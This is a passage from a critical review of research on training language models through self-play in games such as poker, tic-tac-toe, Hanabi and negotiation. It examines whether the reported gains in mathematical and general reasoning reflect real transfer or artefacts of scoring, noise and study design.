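The table does not establish that skills transferred from poker to mathematics. Liu and colleagues describe its figures as "near-perfect transfer" for case analysis, limited transfer for expected value, and amplification for pattern recognition. But if the model had already used case analysis in 71% of its mathematics solutions before it played any poker, the final percentages would be the same without any transfer. Pattern recognition may be more common in mathematics because mathematics problems call for it more often.

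The method was also partly circular. In one prompt, GPT-4.1 had to identify which patterns appeared in both settings, was told "These show transfer", and then had to explain why certain patterns transfer well.

Growth during training is better evidence, because it at least compares the model with its earlier self. The use of expected-value calculation rose from 15% to 78% in poker and from 12% to 28% in mathematics. Its use in mathematics more than doubled even though, by the researchers' ratio, it transferred worst of all the patterns. Sampling error can't explain that increase, because there were more than 15,000 solutions at each point in training, or about ten attempts per problem, if the solutions were divided evenly.

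Even so, poker may not be the cause. The model's reasoning could have become longer or tidier in general, which would give GPT-4.1 more chances to find any pattern it was asked about. One could check this by labeling a habit that poker is unlikely to teach, such as testing an answer on a simple example, and seeing whether it also increased.

All 290 games were poker, so the study can't show that different games teach different patterns. The most informative comparison would be with the models trained on other games. If expected-value calculation in mathematics also rose from 12% to 28% after training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no chance, poker's probabilities would not explain the increase. Liu and colleagues had already trained the tic-tac-toe model, so they would only have needed to label its solutions.

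Frequencies also leave open whether a pattern helps the model solve problems. The first version of the paper illustrates the three patterns with one mathematics solution each, and two of these solutions are wrong. The example of case analysis looks for whole numbers that satisfy

$$m^2 + 2\cdot 3^n = m(2^{n+1} - 1)$$

The model tries $n$ from 0 to 3, finds $m = 6$ and $m = 9$ at $n = 3$, and states that there are no solutions for larger $n$. But at $n = 5$ the equation becomes $m^2 + 486 = 63m$, which has the solutions $m = 9$ and $m = 54$.

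In the expected value example, the model has to average $A + BC + DEF$ over all orderings of six numbers. It replaces the average of $BC$ with the average of $B$ times the average of $C$. That is valid for independent quantities, but $B$ and $C$ are dependent because they are two different members of the same set. If the set contained only 0 and 2, $B$ and $C$ would each average 1, so the model's method would give 1, but $BC$ would always be 0.

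Liu and colleagues include a longer example in their appendix to show case analysis improving during training. They describe the task, from Minerva, as rounding three ages of the universe to the nearest power of ten: its age when helium nuclei formed, when hydrogen atoms formed, and now. The final model answers 20 minutes, 400,000 years and 10 billion years, and they mark all three as correct, though neither 20 nor 400,000 is a power of ten. The original questions may have asked for different kinds of rounding, in which case the answers could be right and the description wrong. But the model's own solution includes a step labelled as rounding to a power of ten, and two of the three results in that step aren't powers of ten. At step 128 of training, the model had correctly written 10 and 100,000 as the nearest powers, but then answered 1 minute and 400,000 years. The final solution is neater,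 but the example is weak evidence that the model's reasoning had improved.

Liu and colleagues sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect ones. Comparing success rates on the same problem with and without a pattern would give better evidence of the pattern's value than its overall frequency does. A causal test would change how much training rewards a pattern while keeping the games the same.

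Liu and colleagues attribute transfer to features that all three training games share: an opponent that keeps changing, an absence of subject knowledge, and a format that makes the model write out its reasoning. This explanation doesn't require each game to teach a separate skill. In the web summary, they add that self-play selects and strengthens patterns that the pretrained model already has. Self-play on three different games could well select the same patterns, which would explain why tic-tac-toe and poker had such similar effects on the larger tests.

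### Rewarding general reasoning

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by changing the reward. It argued that when a player wins, SPIRAL gives the same credit to a habit that would be useful elsewhere, such as listing cases, and to a rule that works only in poker, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. It therefore used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to score the reasoning in games.

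Stratagem uses the same starting model and the same three games as SPIRAL, and the same 400 steps of 128 samples. It replaces the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces a player's replies, with

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + \beta\,\psi$$

$A_{\text{game}}$ is SPIRAL's advantage. The transferability score $\varphi$ is a weighted sum of three ratings, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1:

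$$\varphi = 0.35\,\alpha + 0.35\,\sigma + 0.30\,\rho$$

The ratings cover how abstract the concepts are ($\alpha$), how clearly the reasoning is structured ($\sigma$) and whether it appeals to general principles ($\rho$). GPT-4's instructions include checking whether the logic would still make sense if variables replaced the game's terms.

The evolution score $\psi$ measures how the reasoning develops over a game, with ratings of −1, 0 or 1:

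$$\psi = 0.35\,d + 0.25\,a + 0.40\,c$$

Here $d$ stands for deepening, $a$ for adapting to the opponent and $c$ for coherence with earlier turns. The main runs set $\beta$ to 0.2. GPT-4 scored only some of the games and the rest received the average score of their batch, which kept the cost to about $100 per run.

For example, suppose a player wins with an advantage of 0.76, and GPT-4's ratings give $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\psi = 0.6$. The new advantage is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.50.

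Of the two scores, only $\psi$ rewards a style of reasoning regardless of the result. $\varphi$ multiplies the advantage, so a higher $\varphi$ increases penalties as well as rewards. With an advantage of −1.14 after a loss, a player who reasoned in general terms ($\varphi = 1$) gets the full penalty, while one who relied entirely on poker-specific rules ($\varphi = 0$) gets none. If both styles win equally often, these effects cancel out and $\varphi$ does not push the model toward general reasoning.

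The table compares Stratagem with the starting model and with a SPIRAL model that Feng and colleagues trained using the published code. The "$\varphi$ only" column shows Stratagem without the evolution score.

| Test | Starting model | SPIRAL, re-run | $\varphi$ only | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
| Minerva | 24.3 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
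| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| Average of these eight | 33.1 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Stratagem averaged 5.8 points higher than the re-run SPIRAL model. About two thirds of that lead comes from the three small exams, where Stratagem solved 34 of the 100 problems and the re-run solved 23. On the five larger tests, Stratagem led by 3 points on average, 50.7 to 47.7.

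The re-run of SPIRAL also scored low. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 42.3 for the same three games in their first version, nearly five points higher than the re-run, and Stratagem beats that figure by one point. On the five larger tests, Stratagem's average is almost the same as the 50.4 that Liu and colleagues got from plain self-play on tic-tac-toe, without GPT-4 scores. Comparing runs from one laboratory is usually fairer than comparing across laboratories, but with one run of each method, an unlucky SPIRAL run could account for much of the gain.

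Adding $\varphi$ raised the average on the five larger tests by 2.4 points over the re-run baseline, and adding $\psi$ raised it by another 0.6. Feng and colleagues emphasise the benefit of $\psi$ for contest mathematics, but this was only six more problems solved out of 100. They never tested $\psi$ without $\varphi$. The gain from $\varphi$ is surprising because $\varphi$ rewards general reasoning only when that reasoning wins more often. General reasoning may win more often, or changing the size of the updates may have helped by itself. Shuffling GPT-4's scores among the games would separate these explanations, because the updates would keep the same sizes but those sizes would no longer be linked to the reasoning.

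They also tried five values of $\beta$. The average scores were 40.7 at 0.01, 40.6 at 0.05, 41.7 at 0.1, 43.3 at 0.2 and 38.9 at 0.3. If they picked 0.2 because it scored best on these tests, the headline result is somewhat too high.

The reward did change how the model wrote. Five graduate students rated 50 pieces of game reasoning from each model from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each piece. SPIRAL scored 3.24 for abstraction and 3.08 for progression. With $\varphi$ alone the scores were 3.82 and 3.36, and with both rewards they were 4.06 and 4.18. Scores from two other commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also mostly agreed with GPT-4's on about 200 games.

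This agreement means that people and models recognise the same style, which may not be the same as reasoning well. In an example that Feng and colleagues present as a formal expected-value calculation, Stratagem holds a jack, faces a bet, and writes that folding has no expected loss while calling risks two chips. If the chip already in the pot is counted, folding costs one chip and calling costs two; if it isn't, folding costs nothing and calling costs one. The model mixed the two ways of counting. It still reached the right decision, but a scorer looking for abstract vocabulary could reward the error.

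In unseen games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, Stratagem won more often than the re-run SPIRAL model: 35% against 15% in Snake, 96% against 76% in Pig Dice and 80% against 72% in Truth and Deception. Each game was probably played more than the ten times Feng and colleagues report, because ten matches can't produce a win rate of 76%. If there were only ten, a 20-point gain would amount to two matches. They also applied both methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the model that can already follow instructions. Stratagem beat SPIRAL on all five tests, by 2.8 points on MATH500, 1.6 on GPQA and larger margins on AIME and AMC.

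Stratagem gives modest support to the idea that general habits of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics. Its training relies on GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from that stronger model rather than from the games. Stratagem also rewards the same habits in every game, so it could succeed even if each game did not teach its own skill.

Feng and colleagues also trained a separate Stratagem model on each game. The poker model had the highest average on the eight tests, 42.0, followed by the tic-tac-toe model with 40.7 and the negotiation model with 40.4. This is the same order as in SPIRAL, though the gaps are small and each result comes from one run.

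The negotiation model's strengths differed between the two papers. In the first version of SPIRAL, it had the best OlympiadBench score of the three specialists and the worst Minerva score. In Stratagem, it had the worst OlympiadBench score, 37.5, and the best Minerva score, 42.3. If negotiation taught a distinct skill that mattered for these tests, the negotiation model should have beaten the other specialists on the same test in both papers, since both groups trained the same model on the same game.

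## MARSHAL: a cooperative game beside two competitive ones

SPIRAL scored all three of its games as zero-sum, so its results can't show whether competition matters. In MARSHAL, Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, one on Kuhn poker and one on the cooperative game Mini Hanabi, plus a generalist on all three. SPIRAL started from a base model, whereas MARSHAL started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions and reason step by step.

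Mini Hanabi has eight cards, with three 1s and one 2 in each of two colours. Each player holds three cards, and the team starts with three hints and three lives. Discarding a 2 makes the top score of 4 impossible, and losing the last life reduces the score to zero.

Every model trained for 200 steps. At each step, a specialist trained on 128 trajectories (each one player's moves through one game), and the generalist trained on 128 from each of its three games. The generalist therefore trained on three times as many trajectories as any specialist, whereas SPIRAL gave its multi-game models no extra training.

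### Rewards and credit for each turn

The main reward is the game's result. For the generalist, Yuan and colleagues doubled the tic-tac-toe reward, which puts the best and worst results 4 points apart in every game.

They added two other rewards. A valid move in the right format earns 0.05, while an invalid one costs 10 and ends the game. No game result is worth nearly as much, so training puts heavy pressure on the model to follow the format. The other reward depends on the length $l$ of the reply in tokens:

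$$r_{\text{length}} = 0.5\cdot\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{l-11}{2048-11}\right)$$

As written, this is a bonus, though the paper calls it a penalty. It shrinks from 0.5 for the shortest valid reply to zero at 2,048 tokens. A reply of 1,000 tokens earns about 0.26.

MARSHAL also assigns credit turn by turn. It credits each turn with the rewards received from that turn onwards, then subtracts an average:

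$$R_k = \sum_{j\ge k} r_j, \qquad A_k = R_k - \bar R_p$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, and $\bar R_p$ is the mean of all the totals $R_k$ for player position $p$ in that game. Suppose a Hanabi player receives 0, 1, 0 and 1 points over four turns. The totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the mean for that position is 1.2, the advantages are 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The last turn earned a point but still gets a negative advantage, because few points were left to win by then. This adds noise but doesn't bias training, since the same 1.2 would have been subtracted for any other reply at that turn.

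Keeping a separate mean for each position serves the same purpose as SPIRAL's role-conditioned advantage estimation. Separate means should matter little in Hanabi, where both players get the same points.

Neither correction deals with luck in poker. A game of poker in MARSHAL is a single hand, and a player who holds the king and never folds wins at least one chip, so training reinforces whatever reasoning it wrote. SPIRAL's players played several hands before getting a result, which evens out some of this luck.

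### Scores of models working alone

Yuan and colleagues used seven tests, three of which are new to this report: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), AQUA (254 algebra word problems with five options each) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). They also tested a SPIRAL model, which was trained only on competitive games.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AQUA | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MMLU-STEM | GPQA | Average |
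|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 94.6 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 39.4 | 60.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 87.8 | 94.5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 59.3 | 33.8 | 61.38 |
| Mini Hanabi | 88.1 | 94.7 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 | 36.4 | 62.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 89.1 | 95.2 | 46.5 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 57.6 | 38.9 | 63.54 |
| All three | 89.9 | 94.6 | 52.0 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 59.9 | 34.9 | 62.79 |
| SPIRAL | 87.5 | 94.8 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 63.75 |

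The gains are small, from 0.6 to 3.0 points, compared with 6 to 10 in SPIRAL. Hanabi's gain falls between those of the two competitive games, so these averages do not show that either competition or cooperation works better.

Much of this small gain comes from AQUA, where the starting model's score looks wrong. The model scores 39.8% alone but 80.7% when copies of it debate the answer. MMLU-STEM has a similar gap, 57.1% alone against 87.4% with debate. On the other five tests, debate changes the score by 5 points or less.

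Debating roughly doubles the model's score on AQUA, a test of algebra word problems, but adds less than 3 points on MATH500, so the AQUA gain is unlikely to reflect a doubling in ability. The most likely explanation is that a model working alone often found the right answer but wrote it in a form the scoring scripts didn't recognise, such as a number instead of a letter. AQUA and MMLU-STEM, which both show a large gap between working alone and debating, are the two multiple-choice tests that Yuan and colleagues scored with the Qwen2.5-Math scripts when a model worked alone. GPQA is also multiple choice, but they scored it with a different program, and it shows no such gap. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

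If so, the AQUA gains of 7 to 12 points may mostly reflect better formatting, which the games reward heavily. Leaving AQUA out changes the picture:

| Training | Gain on all seven tests | Gain without AQUA | Gain without AQUA and MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | +0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Mini Hanabi | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | +2.8 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| All three | +2.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
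| SPIRAL | +3.0 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

Of MARSHAL's games, only tic-tac-toe still has a clear gain, and most of that gain comes from solving three more AMC problems and one more AIME problem. MARSHAL therefore provides almost no evidence that Hanabi improves reasoning in a model answering alone, and not much evidence that the other games do.

### Why poker came last

Poker had the highest average of the single games in SPIRAL, and several things could explain its fall in MARSHAL. SPIRAL trained a base model, which has more to gain from practice at writing out reasoning and giving a clear answer. MARSHAL trained Qwen3-4B, which could already do both. Poker's reward is also noisier because each game is a single hand. The amount of practice differed too. SPIRAL gave every run the same number of moves, while MARSHAL gave every specialist the same number of trajectories. A player makes one or two moves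 in a hand of poker and usually three or four in tic-tac-toe, so MARSHAL's poker specialist learned from far fewer replies than its tic-tac-toe specialist.

Chance is also a possible explanation. Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with parts of their method removed, which provides two more runs for each game. The table gives each version's average over the seven tests, with the models again working alone.

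| Version of the method | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Without turn-level credit | 62.7 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Without separate means for each position | 63.9 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Mean of the three versions | 63.4 | 62.5 | 62.3 |

Poker's last place is not a reliable finding, because its average varies by 2.4 points between versions, more than the gap between the best and worst games in the full version. In the version without separate means, poker's average is nearly as high as tic-tac-toe's.

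Tic-tac-toe came first in all three versions. This is mild evidence in its favour, since random rankings would put the same game first each time in one case out of nine. Removing the separate means also raised the average for every game, although the paper describes them as essential. These scores don't suggest that the separate means help with mathematics, though they may be essential for playing well.

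### Debate and teamwork

Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in models working together, so they put each trained model into two existing systems. In MAD (multi-agent debate), one copy of the model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In AutoGen, one copy acts as an assistant that solves the problem, and another stands in for the user and checks the reply. They describe MAD as competitive and AutoGen as cooperative.

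| Training | MAD | Gain | AutoGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.45 | | 79.14 | |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.01 | +2.6 | 80.15 | +1.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.54 | +2.1 | 81.54 | +2.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 73.70 | +1.3 | 81.54 | +2.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 75.24 | +2.8 | 80.34 | +1.2 |
| All three | 75.96 | +3.5 | 82.15 | +3.0 |
| SPIRAL | 73.41 | +1.0 | 80.05 | +0.9 |

In slides for the ICLR conference, Yuan and colleagues present these results as a close match between game and system, with competitive games helping in the competitive system and cooperative games in the cooperative one. The MAD scores fit this pattern, since both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist. In AutoGen, the Hanabi specialist beat the tic-tac-toe specialist but tied with the poker specialist to two decimal places. The poker specialist also gained slightly more in the cooperative system than in the competitive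 one.

Practice with hidden cards, rather than cooperation, would explain the AutoGen scores just as well. Poker and Hanabi both hide cards, and training on Hanabi, the cooperative game, gave no higher AutoGen scores than training on poker.

The Hanabi specialist's gain in AutoGen also comes from just two tests, AIME and AMC, where it solved three more problems each than the starting model. On the other five tests combined it did slightly worse, including a drop of 2.5 points on GPQA.

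The model trained on tic-tac-toe and poker together scored 1.8 points below the generalist in AutoGen but only 0.7 below in MAD. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that cooperative games are necessary for good results in cooperative systems. But nearly nine tenths of the AutoGen gap comes from two AIME problems, one AMC problem and four GPQA questions. The poker specialist also had no cooperative training, yet it scored 1.2 points higher than the two-game model, so a lack of cooperative practice can't be the whole reason the two-game model did worse in AutoGen.

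The reduced versions of the method give two more chances to check the match. The appendix appears to have swapped their MAD and AutoGen scores: as labelled, removing one component would raise every specialist's MAD score by 4 to 7 points and lower every AutoGen score by 6 to 8. With the labels put right, the averages are:

| Version and system | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
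| Without turn-level credit, MAD | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| Without turn-level credit, AutoGen | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| Without separate means, MAD | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Without separate means, AutoGen | 79.2 | 79.0 | 80.3 |

The model trained on Hanabi scores highest in AutoGen when training omits separate means, as the claim predicts, but lowest when it omits turn-level credit. If Hanabi really suited AutoGen, the advantage should persist when training assigns credit differently, so it looks more like noise.

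The evidence is stronger for the generalist, which had the highest average in both systems. An 8-billion-parameter generalist also improved on its own starting model, by 2.6 points in MAD and 3.9 in AutoGen. The generalist's advantage may come from variety or from extra practice. Training a specialist on three times as many games would help separate the two effects.

### How the models worked together

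To see why the generalist did better in debate, Yuan and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to classify its failures on GPQA. System design faults, such as bad formatting and repetition, fell by about 7%. Failures between agents, such as ignoring the other side's argument or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5%.

This is some evidence that game training improves how copies of a model work together. But the generalist also answered 15 more of the 198 questions correctly, and a judge has less reason to look for a breakdown in a debate that ends in the right answer. The analysis leaves out the specialists, so it can't show whether Hanabi or any other particular game led to fewer ignored arguments.

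The paper's examples of reasoning do make that connection. In one, the Hanabi specialist checks an answer in AutoGen and finds that the assistant left out the word that ends the conversation. It treats the omission as a possible sign that the assistant is unsure, much as a Hanabi player looks for the reason behind a partner's hint. In another, the tic-tac-toe specialist identifies itself as the negative side of a debate and looks for a different answer. Both are plausible cases of transfer, but to count as evidence they would need a comparison with the starting model in the same conversations, because the instructions in MAD already tell each debater which side it is on.

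### From tic-tac-toe to Hanabi

Transfer between games looks much larger than transfer to mathematics. The starting model averaged 1.20 points out of 4 in Mini Hanabi, and the Hanabi specialist reached 2.22. The tic-tac-toe specialist, which had never played a cooperative game, reached 2.02, about four fifths of the Hanabi specialist's improvement, and the poker specialist reached 1.80. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tic-tac-toe teaches basic skills such as planning over several turns.

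Finishing replies within the length limit accounts for part of the specialist's score in Mini Hanabi. The team loses all its lives if a player gives an invalid reply, so a model can score much higher just by not running over. A tic-tac-toe specialist trained without the length reward lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games to overlong replies, up from 9.6%, and its average score fell to 1.53. Removing turn-level credit had a similar effect, cutting the average to 1.39. In tic-tac-toe, only the format and length rewards vary from turn to turn, so turn-level credit mostly identifies which replies ran too long.

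Reply length can't explain the whole difference in scores, because if games lost to overlong replies score zero, the remaining games averaged about 2.2 points with the length reward and 1.9 without it.

The transfer is also unreliable. The model trained on both tic-tac-toe and poker averaged only 0.98 in Mini Hanabi, worse than the starting model, even though training on either game alone had produced a large improvement. The paper attributes this to leaving out cooperative games, but that doesn't explain why the models trained on just one of the two games did so well. Training on Hanabi did little for tic-tac-toe, where the Hanabi specialist's results against a search program were almost the same as the starting model's.

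Results in unseen games are a poor guide to which training game will improve reasoning, including mathematics. The model trained on tic-tac-toe and poker got worse at Hanabi but gained 2.8 points on the reasoning tests in MAD. Yuan and colleagues also trained specialists against fixed opponents. A poker specialist trained against a program that plays the game's equilibrium strategy lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero in Hanabi, which suggests invalid moves more than weak strategy. Working alone on the seven reasoning tests, it still averaged 59.9, less than a point below the starting model. A tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a search program also did worse at Hanabi than its self-play counterpart, but averaged 65.9 on the reasoning tests, more than any self-play model in the paper.

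### Later training on cooperative games

Work from 2026 adds only a little to the comparison. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same three games and rewarded it for correctly predicting the other player's reasoning and moves. They also retested the earlier models. On their scale, the Mini Hanabi scores were 58 for the starting model, 63 for SPIRAL, 77 for MARSHAL and 80 for their own model. This supports MARSHAL's gains in Hanabi itself, but their main experiments cover only games.

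In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to reward one another's answers to unlabelled reasoning problems. This raised average scores by 3.0–7.9% across seven tests, but the training involved no games.

Learning to play cooperatively can also leave reasoning scores slightly worse. Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate successful games from *Playpen* (2025), a collection of conversational games that includes Taboo, in which one player describes a word for another to guess. In the final evaluation, the model's game score rose by 36 points, while its score on ordinary tests fell by 1.9. Much of the improvement came from following the rules. After the first stage of training, the model completed 86% of its games, up from 29%. The model learned by imitation, which also improved reasoning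 less than self-play did in SPIRAL, so the result doesn't show that self-play on the same games would fail.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests Hanabi's wider effects in the most detail. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 positions from full-size Hanabi games played by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used reinforcement learning without self-play, rewarding the model according to a language model's ratings of the possible moves. Its Hanabi score, which has a maximum of 25, rose by 7.5 points.

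Ramesh and colleagues then tested the model on four other tasks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing, two sets of 200 games | 61.0%, 60.5% | 73.0%, 71.5% |
| EventQA, longest texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, average of ten attempts | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each choose a number without seeing the others' choices, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The gain of more than 11 points is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. EventQA tests whether a model can keep track of events in a long text, and Hanabi requires similar tracking of hints and discards. Scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, barely changed.

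This supports a specifically cooperative kind of transfer better than anything in MARSHAL does, because the largest gain was in another cooperative task. But Ramesh and colleagues trained no model on a competitive game for comparison, and the move ratings introduced another model's judgement. The effect on mathematics was close to zero. On AIME, the model gave four more correct answers in 300 attempts, and the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73.3%.

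## Negotiation and word games

Players in negotiation and word games mostly talk, whereas Hanabi limits communication to a few hints. Bargaining is the standard example of a mixed-motive game, but SPIRAL's negotiation specialist, which gained 6.0 points on the eight tests, trained on a win-or-lose score. Whether a model would learn something more useful from real bargaining depends first on how that score changes the game.

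### What a win-or-lose score teaches

In the earlier example, Ann values wood at 5 and gold at 10, Ben values them at 12 and 8, and both gain when Ann swaps one wood for one gold. Suppose she could also give four wood for three gold. She would then gain 30 − 20 = 10, and Ben would gain 48 − 24 = 24.

| Trade | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Joint gain | Ann's win-or-lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
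| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 wood for 1 gold | 5 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| 4 wood for 3 gold | 10 | 24 | 34 | −1 |

The larger trade is better for both players and twice as good for Ann. But if the player who gains more wins, Ann loses by making it. If the expected result is zero, training would make the replies that led to the larger trade less probable and those that led to the smaller trade more probable.

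Since refusing to trade guarantees a draw, two skilled players who knew each other's values would agree only to trades that benefit both equally. When values are private, a player can accept a losing trade by mistake. But Ann has no reason to propose a trade she expects to lose by, so Ben should be suspicious of anything she offers.

Playing for a win-or-lose score could still be good practice at reasoning. If the reward were each player's own gain, Ben could judge the one-for-one swap from his own values, since 12 is more than 8. With a win-or-lose score, he also has to estimate Ann's values. A model trained on this score may therefore learn more about inferring what others want, but also learn to avoid some of the deals that help both sides most.

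Liu and colleagues report that SPIRAL's negotiation specialist improved at the game it trained on, winning 39.1% of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 15.6% for the starting model. An instruct model without game training won 46.2%. These win rates don't show how many games ended in a deal or how much the two sides gained together, so the specialist may have learned to trade well or only to refuse losing trades.

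### One negotiation game with three payoffs

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) varies the payoff within a single game, Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10. The players discuss the division and then submit separate proposals. If the proposals don't match, both score zero.

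If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, their rewards are

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y, \qquad R_2 = Y + \lambda X$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the game cooperative, 0 makes it mixed-motive, and −1 makes it strictly competitive. Applied to the gains from Ann and Ben's one-for-one swap, the formula gives Ann 9, 5 or 1 and Ben 9, 4 or −1, so Ben should refuse only when $\lambda$ is −1.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using filtered behaviour cloning. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the dialogues of players who scored above average. This method discards the other dialogues, whereas SPIRAL's method also makes losing replies less probable.

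They then tested the model with a copy of itself and with 60 crowd workers, who earned most of their pay from the points they scored.

| Measure | Mixed-motive, before and after | Cooperative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.7, 12.1 |
| Average score with people | 0.8, 4.9 | 4.6, 11.6 |
| Games ending in a deal, with a copy | 6.8%, 96.4% | 6.8%, 91.0% |
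| Games ending in a deal, with people | 13.3%, 76.5% | 32.7%, 64.0% |

The highest possible average scores in self-play are 7.5 in the mixed-motive game and 15 in the cooperative one. In cooperative play with people, scores peaked at 11.6 and started to fall before the tenth round.

The models improved mostly by reaching deals more often. Since a game without a deal scores zero, dividing the average score by the share of games with a deal gives the average value of a deal. For the mixed-motive model playing a copy of itself, the average deal was worth about 5.9 before training (0.4/0.068) and 6.0 afterwards (5.8/0.964). In the cooperative game, the average value of a deal rose from about 10 to 13.

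The filter helps explain this. In the first mixed-motive round the average score was only 0.4, so even a one-point deal was above average. Training therefore first rewarded agreement on almost any terms. The model also learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, and the share of messages that misstated values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted the agreement fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model didn't learn much about negotiating strategy.

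Self-play wasn't necessary for most of this improvement. A GPT-3.5 model trained to imitate 300 successful human games scored 5.3 with a copy of itself and 4.8 with people, close to the scores after ten rounds of self-play.

The strictly competitive version failed. Few games produced a positive score, so the researchers also kept dialogues that scored zero but ended in a deal. The model got better at reaching deals with itself, but it didn't improve against GPT-4, and preliminary tests suggested it would often fail to reach deals with people.

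In theory, talking should help least in the zero-sum version. Liao and colleagues point out that fully rational players in such a game gain nothing from communicating, because neither has a reason to say anything that would help the other. But the experimental result doesn't show that every form of competitive negotiation training must fail. SPIRAL's specialist improved against an outside opponent, though the two experiments differed in game, model and training method.

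The payoff also changed how the models talked. Cooperative dialogues grew longer, and the players often told each other their exact values. Mixed-motive dialogues became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary. This is direct evidence that the same game teaches different behaviour under different payoffs. However, the main paper reports no tests of mathematics or general reasoning, so it does not show whether the difference extends beyond the game.

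### Adversarial Taboo

More than a year before SPIRAL, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a conversation game improves general reasoning. Its method, SPAG, uses a game called Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unwittingly before the attacker does. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess, winning if it is correct and losing if it is wrong. The game is a draw if neither player has won by the turn limit.

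If the word is "bread", for example, the attacker might ask what people put in a toaster. The defender loses by answering "bread", but can win by working out from the questions that it is the secret word and guessing it. The game is zero-sum with hidden information, like Kuhn poker, but it also requires general knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues trained two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither could follow the rules reliably, so the researchers first trained each to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself, one game for each of 30,000 words. Each model then played itself for three rounds, using words from a list of 50,000. In each round, the researchers collected all the games before training on them. They trained only on the winners' replies, because training on losing replies could damage the model's general use of language. They also mixed in general instruction-following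 examples.

The table gives the geometric mean of scores on eight tests, which cover general knowledge, logic, science and common sense. None is a dedicated mathematics test.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Instruction examples only, best of three epochs | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
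| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The two models gained 3.4 and 2.5 points in total, but a control trained only on imitation and instruction examples, without self-play, achieved about three fifths of each gain. One round of self-play beat that control by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, and three rounds beat it by 1.4 and 1.0. These gains were small, but the average rose with every round for both models.

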